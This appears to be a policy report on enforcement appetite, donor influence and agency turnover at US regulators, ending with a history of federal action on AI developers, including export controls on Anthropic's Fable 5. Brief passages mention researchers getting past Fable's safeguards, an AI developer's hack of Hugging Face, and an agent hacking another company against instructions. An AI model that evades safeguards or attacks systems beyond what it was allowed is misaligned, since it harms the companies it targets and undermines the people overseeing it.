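
*Apparent Downward Trend in OSHA Enforcement* (Deffebach, Kapoor and Keller, 2026) summarises steeper falls in enforcement cited by Democratic senators. According to the senators, citations for wilful violations, the most serious kind, fell 42 percent from April–September 2024 to the same months of 2025. They also reported 29,229 inspections for those six months of 2024. That figure is hard to reconcile with OSHA's total for the full year, so they may have been counting something else.

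At the SEC, enforcement rose and fell under the same president. The table counts only stand-alone cases, which are new cases and exclude follow-on proceedings and actions over late filings. The October to March figures come from *SEC's Enforcement Slowdown May Raise Oversight Questions* (Hodgkins, Abecassis and Haller, 2026). The other figures are the SEC's annual totals, 303 for fiscal 2025 (SEC, 2026) and 235 for fiscal 2026 (SEC, 2026), minus the October to March figures. They are approximate because Hodgkins, Abecassis and Haller may have counted cases slightly differently from the SEC.

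| Period | Stand-alone SEC cases |
|---|---|
| October 2024 to March 2025 | 201 |
| April to September 2025 | 102 |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 67 |
| April to September 2026 | 168 |

The drop from 201 to 67 exaggerates the change. The outgoing leadership hurried to file cases before it lost power, and Foley & Lardner (2026) notes that more than half of the agency's actions in fiscal 2025 came before the inauguration. A federal shutdown then took about six weeks out of the period with 67 cases. Comparing the April-to-September period in each year avoids both problems, and by that measure new cases rose by about 65 percent. The same president was in office throughout, and the same chairman led the agency for nearly all of that time.

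The SEC's previous enforcement director resigned suddenly in March 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Enforcement Activity Drops Dramatically as Agency ‘Resets’* (2026), and the agency named David Woodcock as the new one on 8 April (Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen, 2026). By November the SEC's leaders were encouraging staff to open cases that fit their priorities, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). But the SEC says that fraud cases often need two years or more, so Woodcock can't have started most of the cases it filed by September. More likely, the commissioners approved cases that staff already had in progress. The senator's letter arrived in the same month as Woodcock's appointment, so it's impossible to say whether pressure from Congress helped.

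Enforcement appetite did not recover for every kind of defendant. SEC actions against public companies fell by 71 percent in fiscal 2026 (Randall, 2026, *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins*), while the agency's total fell by only 24 percent, from 456 to 348. Atkins has long argued that large corporate penalties harm shareholders, and the agency says it now prioritizes fraud and individual wrongdoers.

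Lawsuits and criminal prosecutions at EPA have not reliably changed with the party in power either. The studies suggest that a Republican win moderately reduces fines and warning letters on average. Knowing the president's party would not have helped predict the SEC's rise in 2026.

### Departures, vacancies and acting heads

A change of leadership can slow enforcement even if the new leader is as keen to enforce as the old one. The new leader has to learn the open cases, and in the interim staff may put off decisions that a permanent successor could reverse.

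*Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) measured how many career officials leave after elections. It used records from 1988 to 2011 on 3.5 million civilian employees outside the defence departments, excluding political appointees. About 7,000 career senior executives sit just below the appointees and normally stay on when the president changes. In a normal year, 7.7 percent of them left the government, but in a new president's first year the rate rose to 9.3 percent, or about 110 extra departures.

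Their explanation is that senior officials care about pay, what their agency does and their own influence over it. A new president can both change the agency's policy and shut them out of decisions. Departures were accordingly higher in agencies whose mission clashed with the president's politics (liberal agencies under Republicans and conservative ones under Democrats). Over three years that included a transition, an agency with a clashing mission and little presidential attention would lose about 26 percent of its senior executives, compared with about 20 percent for an agency with none of these disadvantages.

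At lower levels, elections had little effect on departures. Mid-level managers were slightly less likely to leave in a president's first year, perhaps because their bosses' departures opened up better jobs. An ordinary transition therefore removes some experienced managers but leaves most investigators in place. However, Bolton and colleagues studied only four transitions, and they measured departures rather than what happened to the cases.

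The number of career senior executives fell by 30 percent in the first year of Trump's second term, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. That is more than three times the departure rate that Bolton and colleagues estimated for a president's first year. Because 30 percent is a net fall, the departure rate was even higher if anyone joined that year.

Political appointees have been leaving quickly too. *Quiet Chaos*, from the Partnership for Public Service, a nonpartisan group that works on government management, counted 27 Senate-confirmed officials who left cabinet departments in the first 18 months of Trump's second term, after serving eight months on average. Eleven had left by the same point in his first term, and the average under George W. Bush, Obama and Biden was about four. Trump has also made 14 percent fewer nominations than the average president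 since Reagan, so more posts have acting heads.

The Federal Vacancies Reform Act limits how long someone may serve as an acting official, but when the time runs out, an agency can delegate the job's duties to the same person with no time limit. The Partnership argues that acting officials concentrate on the near term because they don't expect to stay. This is plausible, but the group offers no count of cases to support it. An acting head can stop enforcement work, as EPA's acting enforcement chief did by signing the March 2025 memo. But it is harder to ask someone who may be gone in eight months to start a two-year investigation of a frontier developer.

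The Commerce Department has lost 32.4 percent of its lower-level appointees in 18 months, the largest share of any cabinet department, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Quick exits*. Commerce runs both CAISI and the export controls that officials used against Anthropic. The figures don't show how many of the 57 people who left had worked on AI.

### Why expertise returns more slowly than appetite

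Both the appetite for enforcement and the expertise to carry it out fell at the SEC. A new leader can restore the appetite on the first day, but not the expertise, which consists of people who know how to trace a payment, question an engineer or recognise a misleading filing.

The SEC lost 871 employees in fiscal 2025, about 18 percent of its workforce, according to *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit office. The enforcement division lost 235 of its 1,305 staff, also 18 percent. Most of those who left the SEC took an incentive to go, and a hiring freeze made them hard to replace. Industry fees fund the SEC, but this did not protect its staff. The Reuters reporter Gillison noted that the whole federal government shrank by 12 percent over a longer period.

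Most of the fall and later rise in new SEC cases probably reflects what the agency's leaders were willing to file. An 18 percent loss of enforcement staff can't explain why new cases fell by two thirds, even allowing for the rush and the shutdown, or why they rose again in 2026, when the SEC had made some targeted hires but was still much smaller than before.

The loss of expertise is harder to count, and it may show up later, when new recruits have to work out anything their predecessors didn't write down. Of 61 SEC employees GAO interviewed in mid-2025, 33 said departing colleagues had taken specialist or unique knowledge with them. The interviewees weren't a representative sample, but the SEC's inspector general found something similar among the staff who check company filings. That group had lost 27 of its 299 members in about six months. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Staff Cuts Threaten Company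 Filing Reviews, Watchdog Says* (2025) reported that those who remained were working with "inconsistent documentation and a lack of comprehensive guidance".

An enforcement office that loses staff could take longer than a presidential term to recover. Suppose an office of 100 investigators loses 18, then each year hires six more people than leave. If a recruit needs two years before leading a complex case, the office is back to full size after three years and to full strength after five. An AI enforcement office might need longer still, because the engineers it would have to recruit can usually earn far more at the companies it investigates.

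## Donor ties and lenient enforcement

Elections, budgets and new leaders change how an agency treats everyone it regulates. A company that wants better treatment for itself can build a donor tie, which is a link to politicians that the company or its executives form through campaign money or lobbying. Federal law bars corporations from giving directly to candidates for federal office, so most of the research is on their political action committees (PACs). A corporate PAC collects money from the company's managers and staff, and can give a candidate up to $10,000 over a two-year election cycle.

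### Three meanings of capture

Critics often call a lenient regulator "captured", but they can mean quite different things by it.

When a donor receives lenient enforcement, it may have bought that leniency with money or other help. The best proof would be a message or a witness linking the two, but people who make such deals avoid leaving records. *Negation of Sanctions* (Fulmer, Knill and Yu, 2023) mentions that executives and politicians use the code "LDL", for "let us discuss live", to keep these conversations out of writing. Without a record, researchers have to look for patterns. If companies are buying favours, leniency should go to donors and not to similar companies that gave nothing, and it should end when the politician they backed leaves office.

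A legislator can also press an agency to go easy on a company that has made no donations, perhaps because it employs many voters. Leniency should then depend on how much power the legislator has over the agency. In *Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement*, Heese (2014) found that companies with many workers for their size were less likely to face an SEC accounting case between 1982 and 2012, even after controlling for donations and even though their accounts were of lower quality. The difference was larger for companies based in the districts of senior members of the committees that oversee the SEC.

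Finally, an official may be lenient because they share the industry's views. In that case, leniency would probably begin when the official takes office and cover donors and non-donors alike. International Business Times reported that Eric Holder, attorney general under Obama, told senators it had become difficult to prosecute large banks when charges might harm the national economy. A large bank would benefit from that belief whether or not it had donated. Holder later said that no company was above the law.

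Lenient treatment of donors can have more than one explanation. Scott Pruitt, an EPA administrator in Trump's first term, had called himself a "leading advocate against the EPA's activist agenda". While he ran the agency, one of his three largest energy donors paid no environmental penalties for the first time in two decades, and another's fines fell by half, according to Heitz, Wang and Wang's *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement*. This could be a purchased favour, or an official with Pruitt's opinions might have been just as lenient with companies that never gave him anything. Telling the two apart would require knowing what happened to those companies' fines too.

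### Penalties for connected companies

*Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia, 2014) examined companies that had to correct their published accounts, a step known as a restatement that often prompts the SEC to consider a case. The study covered more than 7,300 restatements between 1996 and 2006, according to International Business Times. Companies with long-term political ties through donations and lobbying were less likely to face an enforcement action, and paid lower penalties if they did. An extra $1 million in PAC donations over five years was associated with half the probability of prosecution. At $10,000 each, that is a hundred donations, so the estimate describes companies with ties to many members of Congress rather than to a single senator.

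Donations to politicians in a strong position to press the SEC had more effect than other donations, which fits the idea of pressure from legislators. Money spent on lobbyists who used to work at the SEC also had more effect than other lobbying. The lobbying result is harder to interpret, because former officials may just know which arguments persuade their old colleagues. Correia suggests that legislators need not contact the SEC at all, because its officials can see that a company has powerful political allies and expect trouble over the agency's budget if they pursue it.

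The companies Correia studied chose whether to donate, so something else about them may explain the gap. Heitz and colleagues avoided this problem by using close elections, as Bergquist did for governors. They studied companies whose PACs had backed candidates in congressional races decided by less than five points between 1980 and 2010, so every company in the sample had donated. For each company, they calculated the share of its candidates in close races who won, then checked how regulators enforced the Clean Air Act against it the following year.

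Companies did better on penalties when more of the candidates they backed won: they faced about as many investigations as other companies, but fewer and smaller penalties. A 32-percentage-point increase (one standard deviation) in the share of a company's candidates who won was associated with penalties about 4.4 percent lower. On the same estimate, a company whose candidates all won would pay roughly 13 percent less than one whose candidates all lost. Most companies pay nothing in most years, so these percentages combine a lower chance of any fine with smaller fines.

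Lower pollution doesn't seem to explain why connected companies received lower penalties. Air monitors within two miles of their plants showed no clear difference, except perhaps slightly more carbon monoxide. Penalties also rose again after a company's connected politician lost office, as one would expect if the tie had kept them low.

The effect was larger for companies that had given a winning candidate the full $10,000 and those with allies on the committees that fund or oversee the EPA. The committee results are weaker than they look, because about 91 percent of the observations had an ally on an appropriations committee, leaving only 9 percent for comparison. Heitz and colleagues also report that ties to Republicans helped and ties to Democrats didn't, but for the size of fines the two estimates are nearly the same and the Democratic one is less precise.

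This is the best evidence that donor ties cause leniency. It doesn't cleanly distinguish a purchased favour from pressure by a legislator, since the donation creates the tie and the legislator's power seems to make the tie useful. But it is evidence against shared views as the whole explanation, because an official who sympathised with industry would have no reason to favour the companies whose candidates happened to win.

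### Executives accused of fraud

Executives have their own reasons to want political friends. The SEC can fine them and ban them from running public companies, and the Justice Department can try to put them in prison. Fulmer and colleagues studied 522 executives at 225 companies whom the SEC accused of fraud, in cases filed from 1999 to 2013. They added together what each executive and the company's PAC gave during the years of the fraud. An extra $10,000 a year went with:

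- a fine smaller by 1.88 percent of annual pay, or about $60,000;
- a ban 53 days shorter;
- a 2.67 percent lower probability of a criminal investigation;
- for those whom the government prosecuted, 89 fewer days in prison.

The last figure is about 40 percent of the average prison time in the sample, counting the many executives who got none. It's hard to believe that $10,000 has so large an effect. Company PACs supplied more than 95 percent of the money linked to earnings fraud, by far the most common kind, so the study largely compares executives at politically active companies with executives elsewhere. The first group may just have had better lawyers. The researchers used company size and market share as crude stand-ins for lawyer quality. The link between donations and lighter penalties also remained in tests around a 2002 change in campaign finance law and in a matched sample.

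Fulmer and colleagues argue that donations help companies partly by delaying their cases. SEC cases took 1.39 years on average from filing to resolution, and those already open for a long time when a new commissioner arrived tended to end in lighter penalties. If companies can use donations to delay cases, they can outlast an official who wants to punish them.

The test of this idea is weak, however. The researchers used donations to predict how old each case would get, then checked whether cases with a high predicted age ended in lighter penalties. Because donations were the only input to the prediction, the predicted age is just the donation figure in different units. The test therefore mostly repeats the finding that donors got lighter penalties, and can't show that delay was the reason. Their evidence that donations work by leaving enforcers short of money and staff has the same problem.

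Cao, Naughton, Rogo and Zhang report in *Are CEO Political Donations Linked to the Risk of SEC Enforcement Actions?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that chief executives increase their political donations while their companies are misreporting their accounts. The executives' personal donations were 88.9 percent higher in years that the SEC later identified as years of misconduct. The donations jumped in the first such year and went mostly to candidates for the House of Representatives, who face election every two years. When the SEC did act against a company, chief executives who had given more were less likely to face a suit themselves. Many scholars think that donors give mainly out of conviction, as Wiedemann (2022) notes in a paper on donations to state attorneys general, but conviction doesn't explain why executives would give more during misreporting.

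Inflated accounts can also raise a chief executive's bonus, leaving more money to donate, but that wouldn't explain why donations to presidential candidates and PACs showed no detectable increase. A bigger limitation is that the data include only misconduct the SEC acted on. If donations kept the SEC from acting at all in some cases, Cao and colleagues would have missed the most successful donors.

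### When the investigation comes first

Companies may also donate because they are already under investigation. In *Lobbying Against Enforcement*, Steel used nearly two decades of SEC investigation records, some from a freedom of information request, to see how companies react. Politically active companies raised their lobbying spending by about 32 percent once they were under investigation. They also moved PAC money towards incumbents, party leaders and committee leaders, though the evidence that they gave more in total was weaker.

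Steel compared changes at investigated companies with changes at other companies over the same period. A scandal might cause both an investigation and more lobbying, so Steel also looked at investigations that began for reasons outside a company's control, such as SEC sweeps of a whole industry or differences in backlogs between SEC regions. The results held for these investigations too. They show that companies behave as if political spending helps, but Steel didn't test whether it does.

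If investigations lead donors to spend more, a simple comparison will show big spenders facing more cases. That would hide any leniency their money bought, so reverse causation can't easily explain why Correia found fewer cases against donors. It's a more serious problem for studies that find extra scrutiny of donors.

Company size could bias the results in either direction. Large companies donate more and can afford better compliance departments, but they also have more plants to inspect and more complicated accounts. Controls and matching adjust only for differences that researchers can measure, so Heitz and colleagues also compared each company with itself over time, as Gulen and Myers did with facilities.

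Correia used political spending by other companies of similar size in the same industry as an instrument, meaning a variable that changes how much a company gives but affects enforcement in no other way. The second condition is doubtful, because trouble in an industry might lead all its companies to spend more while the SEC watches all of them more closely.

Close elections provide more convincing evidence because chance helps decide which donors have an ally in office. But they measure only the value of a few extra winners. A company with dozens of allies loses little when one is defeated, so the 4.4 percent in the EPA study may understate the value of a whole network of ties.

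### Why connected companies get more SEC letters

SEC staff must review every listed company's filings at least once every three years, and they send a comment letter if something needs explaining or correcting. Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017), in *Is the SEC captured?*, found that politically connected companies get more of these letters than other companies, when they should get fewer if politicians protected their donors from the whole agency.

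The researchers used 33,084 company-years from 2005 to 2012 and matched PAC donors with similar non-donors that the same SEC office had reviewed in the same year. The donors had a 38.5 percent chance of receiving a letter, compared with 33.7 percent for the non-donors. Reviews of donors also covered more issues, took longer and involved more senior staff. Even the top donors to legislators who oversee the SEC were more likely to get a letter.

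Heese and colleagues could match only 768 of 4,301 donor company-years with non-donors, probably because few companies as large as the biggest donors give nothing. But the results were in the same direction in an analysis of the full sample and in tests with two sets of instrumental variables, one of which used voter turnout in a company's home state.

They offer four ways to square this with the studies that found leniency:

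- The SEC's reviewers and enforcement lawyers may work together to help connected companies fix problems before they become cases. The researchers doubt this, partly because current and former officials describe no such coordination.
- Politics may affect only enforcement. Commissioners, who are political appointees, vote on whether to bring a case but have no direct say over letters. This would explain why connected companies get lighter penalties, but not why they get more letters.
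- Staff may treat political ties as a warning sign and look harder at connected companies, which then correct their mistakes early and give the SEC less to prosecute. The researchers think this most likely.
- Companies prone to fraud may underreport their donations, which would make donors look cleaner than they are.

A mixture of the second and third explanations seems most plausible. Early correction could account for part of Correia's result, since some restatements begin with a comment letter. If connected companies get more letters, more of their restatements may involve errors that staff caught and nobody would prosecute. But early correction doesn't explain why connected companies paid less in EPA cases even though they polluted as much and faced as many investigations as other companies.

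Donor ties did not reduce routine scrutiny at either agency. Any leniency came later, in decisions about whether to bring a case or how much to demand. Politics can still affect routine work, though, since Heese's earlier study found that companies with many workers for their size got fewer letters as well.

AI cases would be vulnerable to leniency at the later stage, when commissioners decide whether to settle. An FTC investigator could question a frontier developer thoroughly about its safety tests, and the commissioners could still settle for very little. An outsider who counted only investigations would miss this leniency.

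### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and groups that hide their donors ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The total includes donors with opposing goals. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to a candidate's campaign.

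Leading the Future, the largest network, wants lighter regulation. Fortune (2025) described it at its launch as a $100 million effort to support AI-friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. Its main super PAC had raised $75.5 million by 31 March 2026, $75 million of it from four people. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz, and $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. An affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors, as Citation Needed points out, so the public filings are incomplete.

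On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety and has ties to three super PACs. One of those super PACs raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). An unsigned tracker, *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* (2026), attributes $1.6 million of spending up to early March to committees linked to Meta.

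Ads funded by AI super PACs often had little to do with AI. Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One ad praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". A donor who backs both parties can expect to have allies in office whichever party wins.

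The two main AI super PAC networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had written an AI regulation bill as a New York legislator. He lost in June. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) takes these figures from an analysis of federal filings by The Intercept, which also found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. The Intercept's own article, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), links the change of tactics to a backlash in both parties.

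Spending alone does not show that anyone changed an enforcement decision. Most of this money aimed to influence who writes the law, and donors can gain from a milder law, perhaps one they helped to draft, even if officials enforce it just as strictly. The estimates from the EPA and SEC studies also cannot be applied to these sums, because those studies mostly measured PAC donations with legal limits. Heitz and colleagues ended their data in 2010 because super PACs made it easier for donors to hide from then on.

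OpenAI's president, Brockman, and Anthropic have funded opposite sides of the debate over AI rules, but this alone does not show that the government has rewarded or punished either company for it. The Commerce Department issued its June order on Fable 5 a few months after Anthropic had funded the campaign for stricter rules. Officials may have wanted to punish the company, or they may have thought the model was dangerous. Telling which would require knowing how they treated similar models from other developers and who contacted them before they decided. Brockman's donations did not stop California's attorney general from suing OpenAI in November, but they went to a network that was trying to influence different politicians.

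## How federal policy toward AI companies has swung since 2023

After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, federal officials pulled back from enforcement against AI companies. In spring 2026, under the same president, they started to intervene again, in one case more forcefully than the Biden administration had. Congress passed no law on frontier models in those years, so any change in the rules came from the executive branch.

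### The 2023 order and its repeal

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies training the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute about industry's role in national defence. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The repeal changed the law, because it removed a duty rather than leaving it in place for officials to ignore. But when a president can create or cancel a duty alone, the law can change as fast as the appetite for enforcing it. If the reporting rule had been in a statute, Trump would have needed Congress to repeal it, though his officials could still have declined to enforce it.

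### Operation AI Comply and the Rytr order

In September 2024, four months before the repeal, the FTC announced cases against five companies in a sweep it called Operation AI Comply. The law firm Reed Smith notes that FTC staff regarded three of the five as an old kind of case about deceptive business opportunities. None of the companies was a frontier developer. The FTC relied on Section 5, which hadn't changed, so the sweep mainly reflected the agency leaders' appetite for a coordinated set of AI cases.

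The most disputed case was against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce customer reviews. The Democratic majority argued that Rytr was giving its subscribers the means to deceive shoppers, and pointed to records showing that some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. The majority also called the service unfair because it could produce reviews in bulk without regard for accuracy and had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled and agreed to stop selling any service for generating reviews. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. The outgoing majority approved the final order over their objections on 16 December 2024, five weeks before the inauguration.

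In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review all its final orders and seek to "modify or set-aside any that unduly burden AI innovation". It also called for a review of investigations begun under Biden, any of which the FTC could have dropped without announcing it.

The Rytr order lasted just over a year. On 22 December 2025 Ferguson, by then chairman, and Mark Meador voted 2–0 to set it aside. They were the only members left on the five-seat commission after Trump dismissed the Democrats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). Inside Privacy calls the vote the FTC's first action to implement the plan. Eleven days earlier, Trump had signed an order aimed at state AI laws, according to Alston & Bird. A later section covers that order.

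Ferguson and Meador gave their reasons in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. The 2024 complaint never alleged that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr, or that the company knew of one. The tool also had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the majority's theory would also condemn the makers of pencils, printers and typewriters. Ferguson and Meador said the complaint's unfairness claim identified no substantial injury to consumers. They concluded that Rytr hadn't broken the law, so the order protected nobody and burdened innovation.

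They had a point about the law, because unfairness requires actual or likely injury, and the number of reviews generated doesn't show how many shoppers were deceived. But it is hard to think of an honest reason for one subscriber to generate thousands of customer reviews. Commissioners who wanted to save the case could have told staff to find out where those reviews ended up.

The main change was in enforcement appetite, because Section 5 was the same in both years. Ferguson had published his view of the case before Trump won the election, so he didn't get it from the White House. But he left the order alone for most of 2025 and acted only after the White House had asked for a review. The change in the FTC's membership made the reversal possible, and the Action Plan probably determined when it happened.

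The FTC's procedure for changing orders did not protect the Rytr order. The agency must normally tell a company why it wants to change an order and give it thirty days to respond, but Rytr agreed to the change and waived that right. Both the agency and the company wanted the order gone, and no one else was responsible for defending it.

In its announcement, the FTC promised to keep pursuing companies that use AI to break the law or that mislead consumers about what their AI can do. Its order cited the case against DoNotPay as an example, but the order in that case dates from 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office, so it is not evidence of the new leadership's willingness to bring such cases. A developer that advertised safety tests nobody ran could still face an ordinary deception case, but one whose customers misused its chatbot would now have a much better defence.

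### Mythos and the order on voluntary reviews

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Trump officials had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI, as Bullock recounts, but some now talked of requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model, as drug companies must from the FDA. Worries about systems like Mythos then led the White House to draft an executive order on reviewing frontier models, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026).

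Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning and reportedly passed on the industry's fear that voluntary reviews would become a licensing system. Fortune (2026) also reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, played a key role in the lobbying. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

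Twelve days later Trump signed a nearly identical order. The main change, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, was that developers would offer the government up to 30 days of early access instead of up to 90. The text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out how the reviews should work:

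- Agencies build a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered".
- A developer may ask whether its model is covered and, if so, may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

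Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create any mandatory licence or approval, so a developer that skips the review breaks no rule. Like most executive orders, this one also gives nobody a right to sue to enforce it, so if agencies had never designed the system, nobody could have used the order to make them.

The order added some capacity by requiring agencies to set up the test and a clearinghouse for software flaws, but it gave officials no new power over developers. Its one direct instruction about enforcement appetite was for the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The wording could cover a developer whose own agent hacks another company, though the main federal hacking offences require intent, which would be hard to prove if the agent had acted against instructions.

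Appetite for overseeing developers had risen, fallen and risen again in about two months, without an election or a change in the law. Party explains little of this. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among those who wanted the order signed, and that Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the pro-Trump right had asked for mandatory testing. Sacks and Zuckerberg, who got the signing postponed, were also Trump's allies.

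### The export controls on Fable 5

Frazier and Rozenshtein warned on 26 May that, without an orderly process, the White House would put together a hasty response to an AI cyber threat. They called this "a recipe for overreach". The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's new models 17 days later.

Anthropic released two models on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order and nearly two months before agencies had to finish designing the reviews. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos went only to a few partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards, and the government heard about it. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either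 model. The rule applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

The legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick relied partly on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and partly on a rule against helping military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that nobody had previously used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

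It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Users receive the model's answers, but not its weights or source code. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce advised that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can use a model's answers to train a copy of it, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States already exempt compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reverse-engineer them.

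The letter looks even stranger given Commerce's recent record. In the last days of the Biden administration, the department issued a rule putting the weights of advanced models under export control. In May 2025 Trump's officials announced that they were rescinding it, and Mayer Brown describes their position as a policy of non-enforcement. Within 13 months, the department went from not enforcing a written rule about model weights to controlling access to two models without a written rule. The statute hadn't changed and the department had gained no obvious new capacity, but officials' appetite for enforcement had changed, and they stretched the law to fit it.

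The danger is in dispute. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic says that several weaker models found the same software flaws, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. If that is right, switching off Fable kept almost nothing from foreign attackers. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

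### How the restriction ended

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Three days later Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a set of trusted partners from the controls on Mythos. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, ending a standoff that had lasted 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable was available again on 1 July.

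Anthropic made concessions along the way. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless requests. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. These promises are voluntary, but Anthropic made them knowing that Commerce could send another letter. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, saw as a further reason to avoid a fight.

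The best argument for what Commerce did is that it got a fix in less than three weeks, when an FTC case could have taken years. But a narrower demand, such as a deadline for Anthropic to fix the flaw, might have achieved the same result without cutting off every user in the world.

In late June, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. Officials had to approve each user, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Bove cites Politico's reporting that officials had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive resisted. Commerce may therefore have used compulsion because a request had failed. That weakens the theory that it was retaliating for political reasons,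 but doesn't rule it out. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

### Secret reviews and a "morally binding" pledge

The White House finished designing the voluntary reviews in early August but still hadn't published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). 高 reports that officials would show the details only to companies at a closed meeting, and that the reviews exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it was using and why it had restricted Anthropic. Bessent, Lutnick and the national cyber director led the work jointly. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told 高 that companies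 cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

At the end of September, after OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a joint commitment to better internal controls and independent audits. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. When asked about misuse, Trump said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch wrongdoers. He didn't mention the FTC, the agency best placed to act if a company made false public statements about its audits.

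The pledge did not change the law or enforcement capacity. In June, officials were ready to use drastic powers over a model's cyber capabilities, but in September they showed little interest in ordinary enforcement against developers whose controls had failed.

### Why a design must restrain both neglect and overreach

Much of the debate about enforcement appetite assumes that the danger is too little enforcement. The Rytr reversal is an example if the original order was sound. The opposite happened in the Fable 5 case, where officials who had built no regular process suddenly decided to act and used the most readily available power. Their earlier neglect helped cause this overreach. If the reviews had been in place by 9 June, the government might have found the flaw before the public had the model.

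A law can guard against neglect by requiring an official to open an inquiry after a serious incident, or by letting someone else sue if the official does nothing. It can guard against overreach by requiring published criteria, a written explanation, restrictions no wider than the danger, and a chance for the company to respond. FTC procedure already gives companies most of these protections against overreach. A company facing an FTC complaint gets a trial and two appeals, whereas the letter Anthropic received took effect immediately.

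Some restraints on overreach would make neglect worse. A law that let Commerce restrict a model only if three agencies agreed might have stopped the June letter, but it would also let a reluctant official at any of the three block a justified case. EPA's March 2025 memo used the same approach. A time limit would do less harm. If an emergency restriction lapsed after, for example, 14 days unless a court extended it, officials could still act on the first day but would soon have to defend their reasons. Ordinary lawsuits are too slow to be the only check. The customer's suit against the Fable controls was only a week old when Commerce withdrew them.

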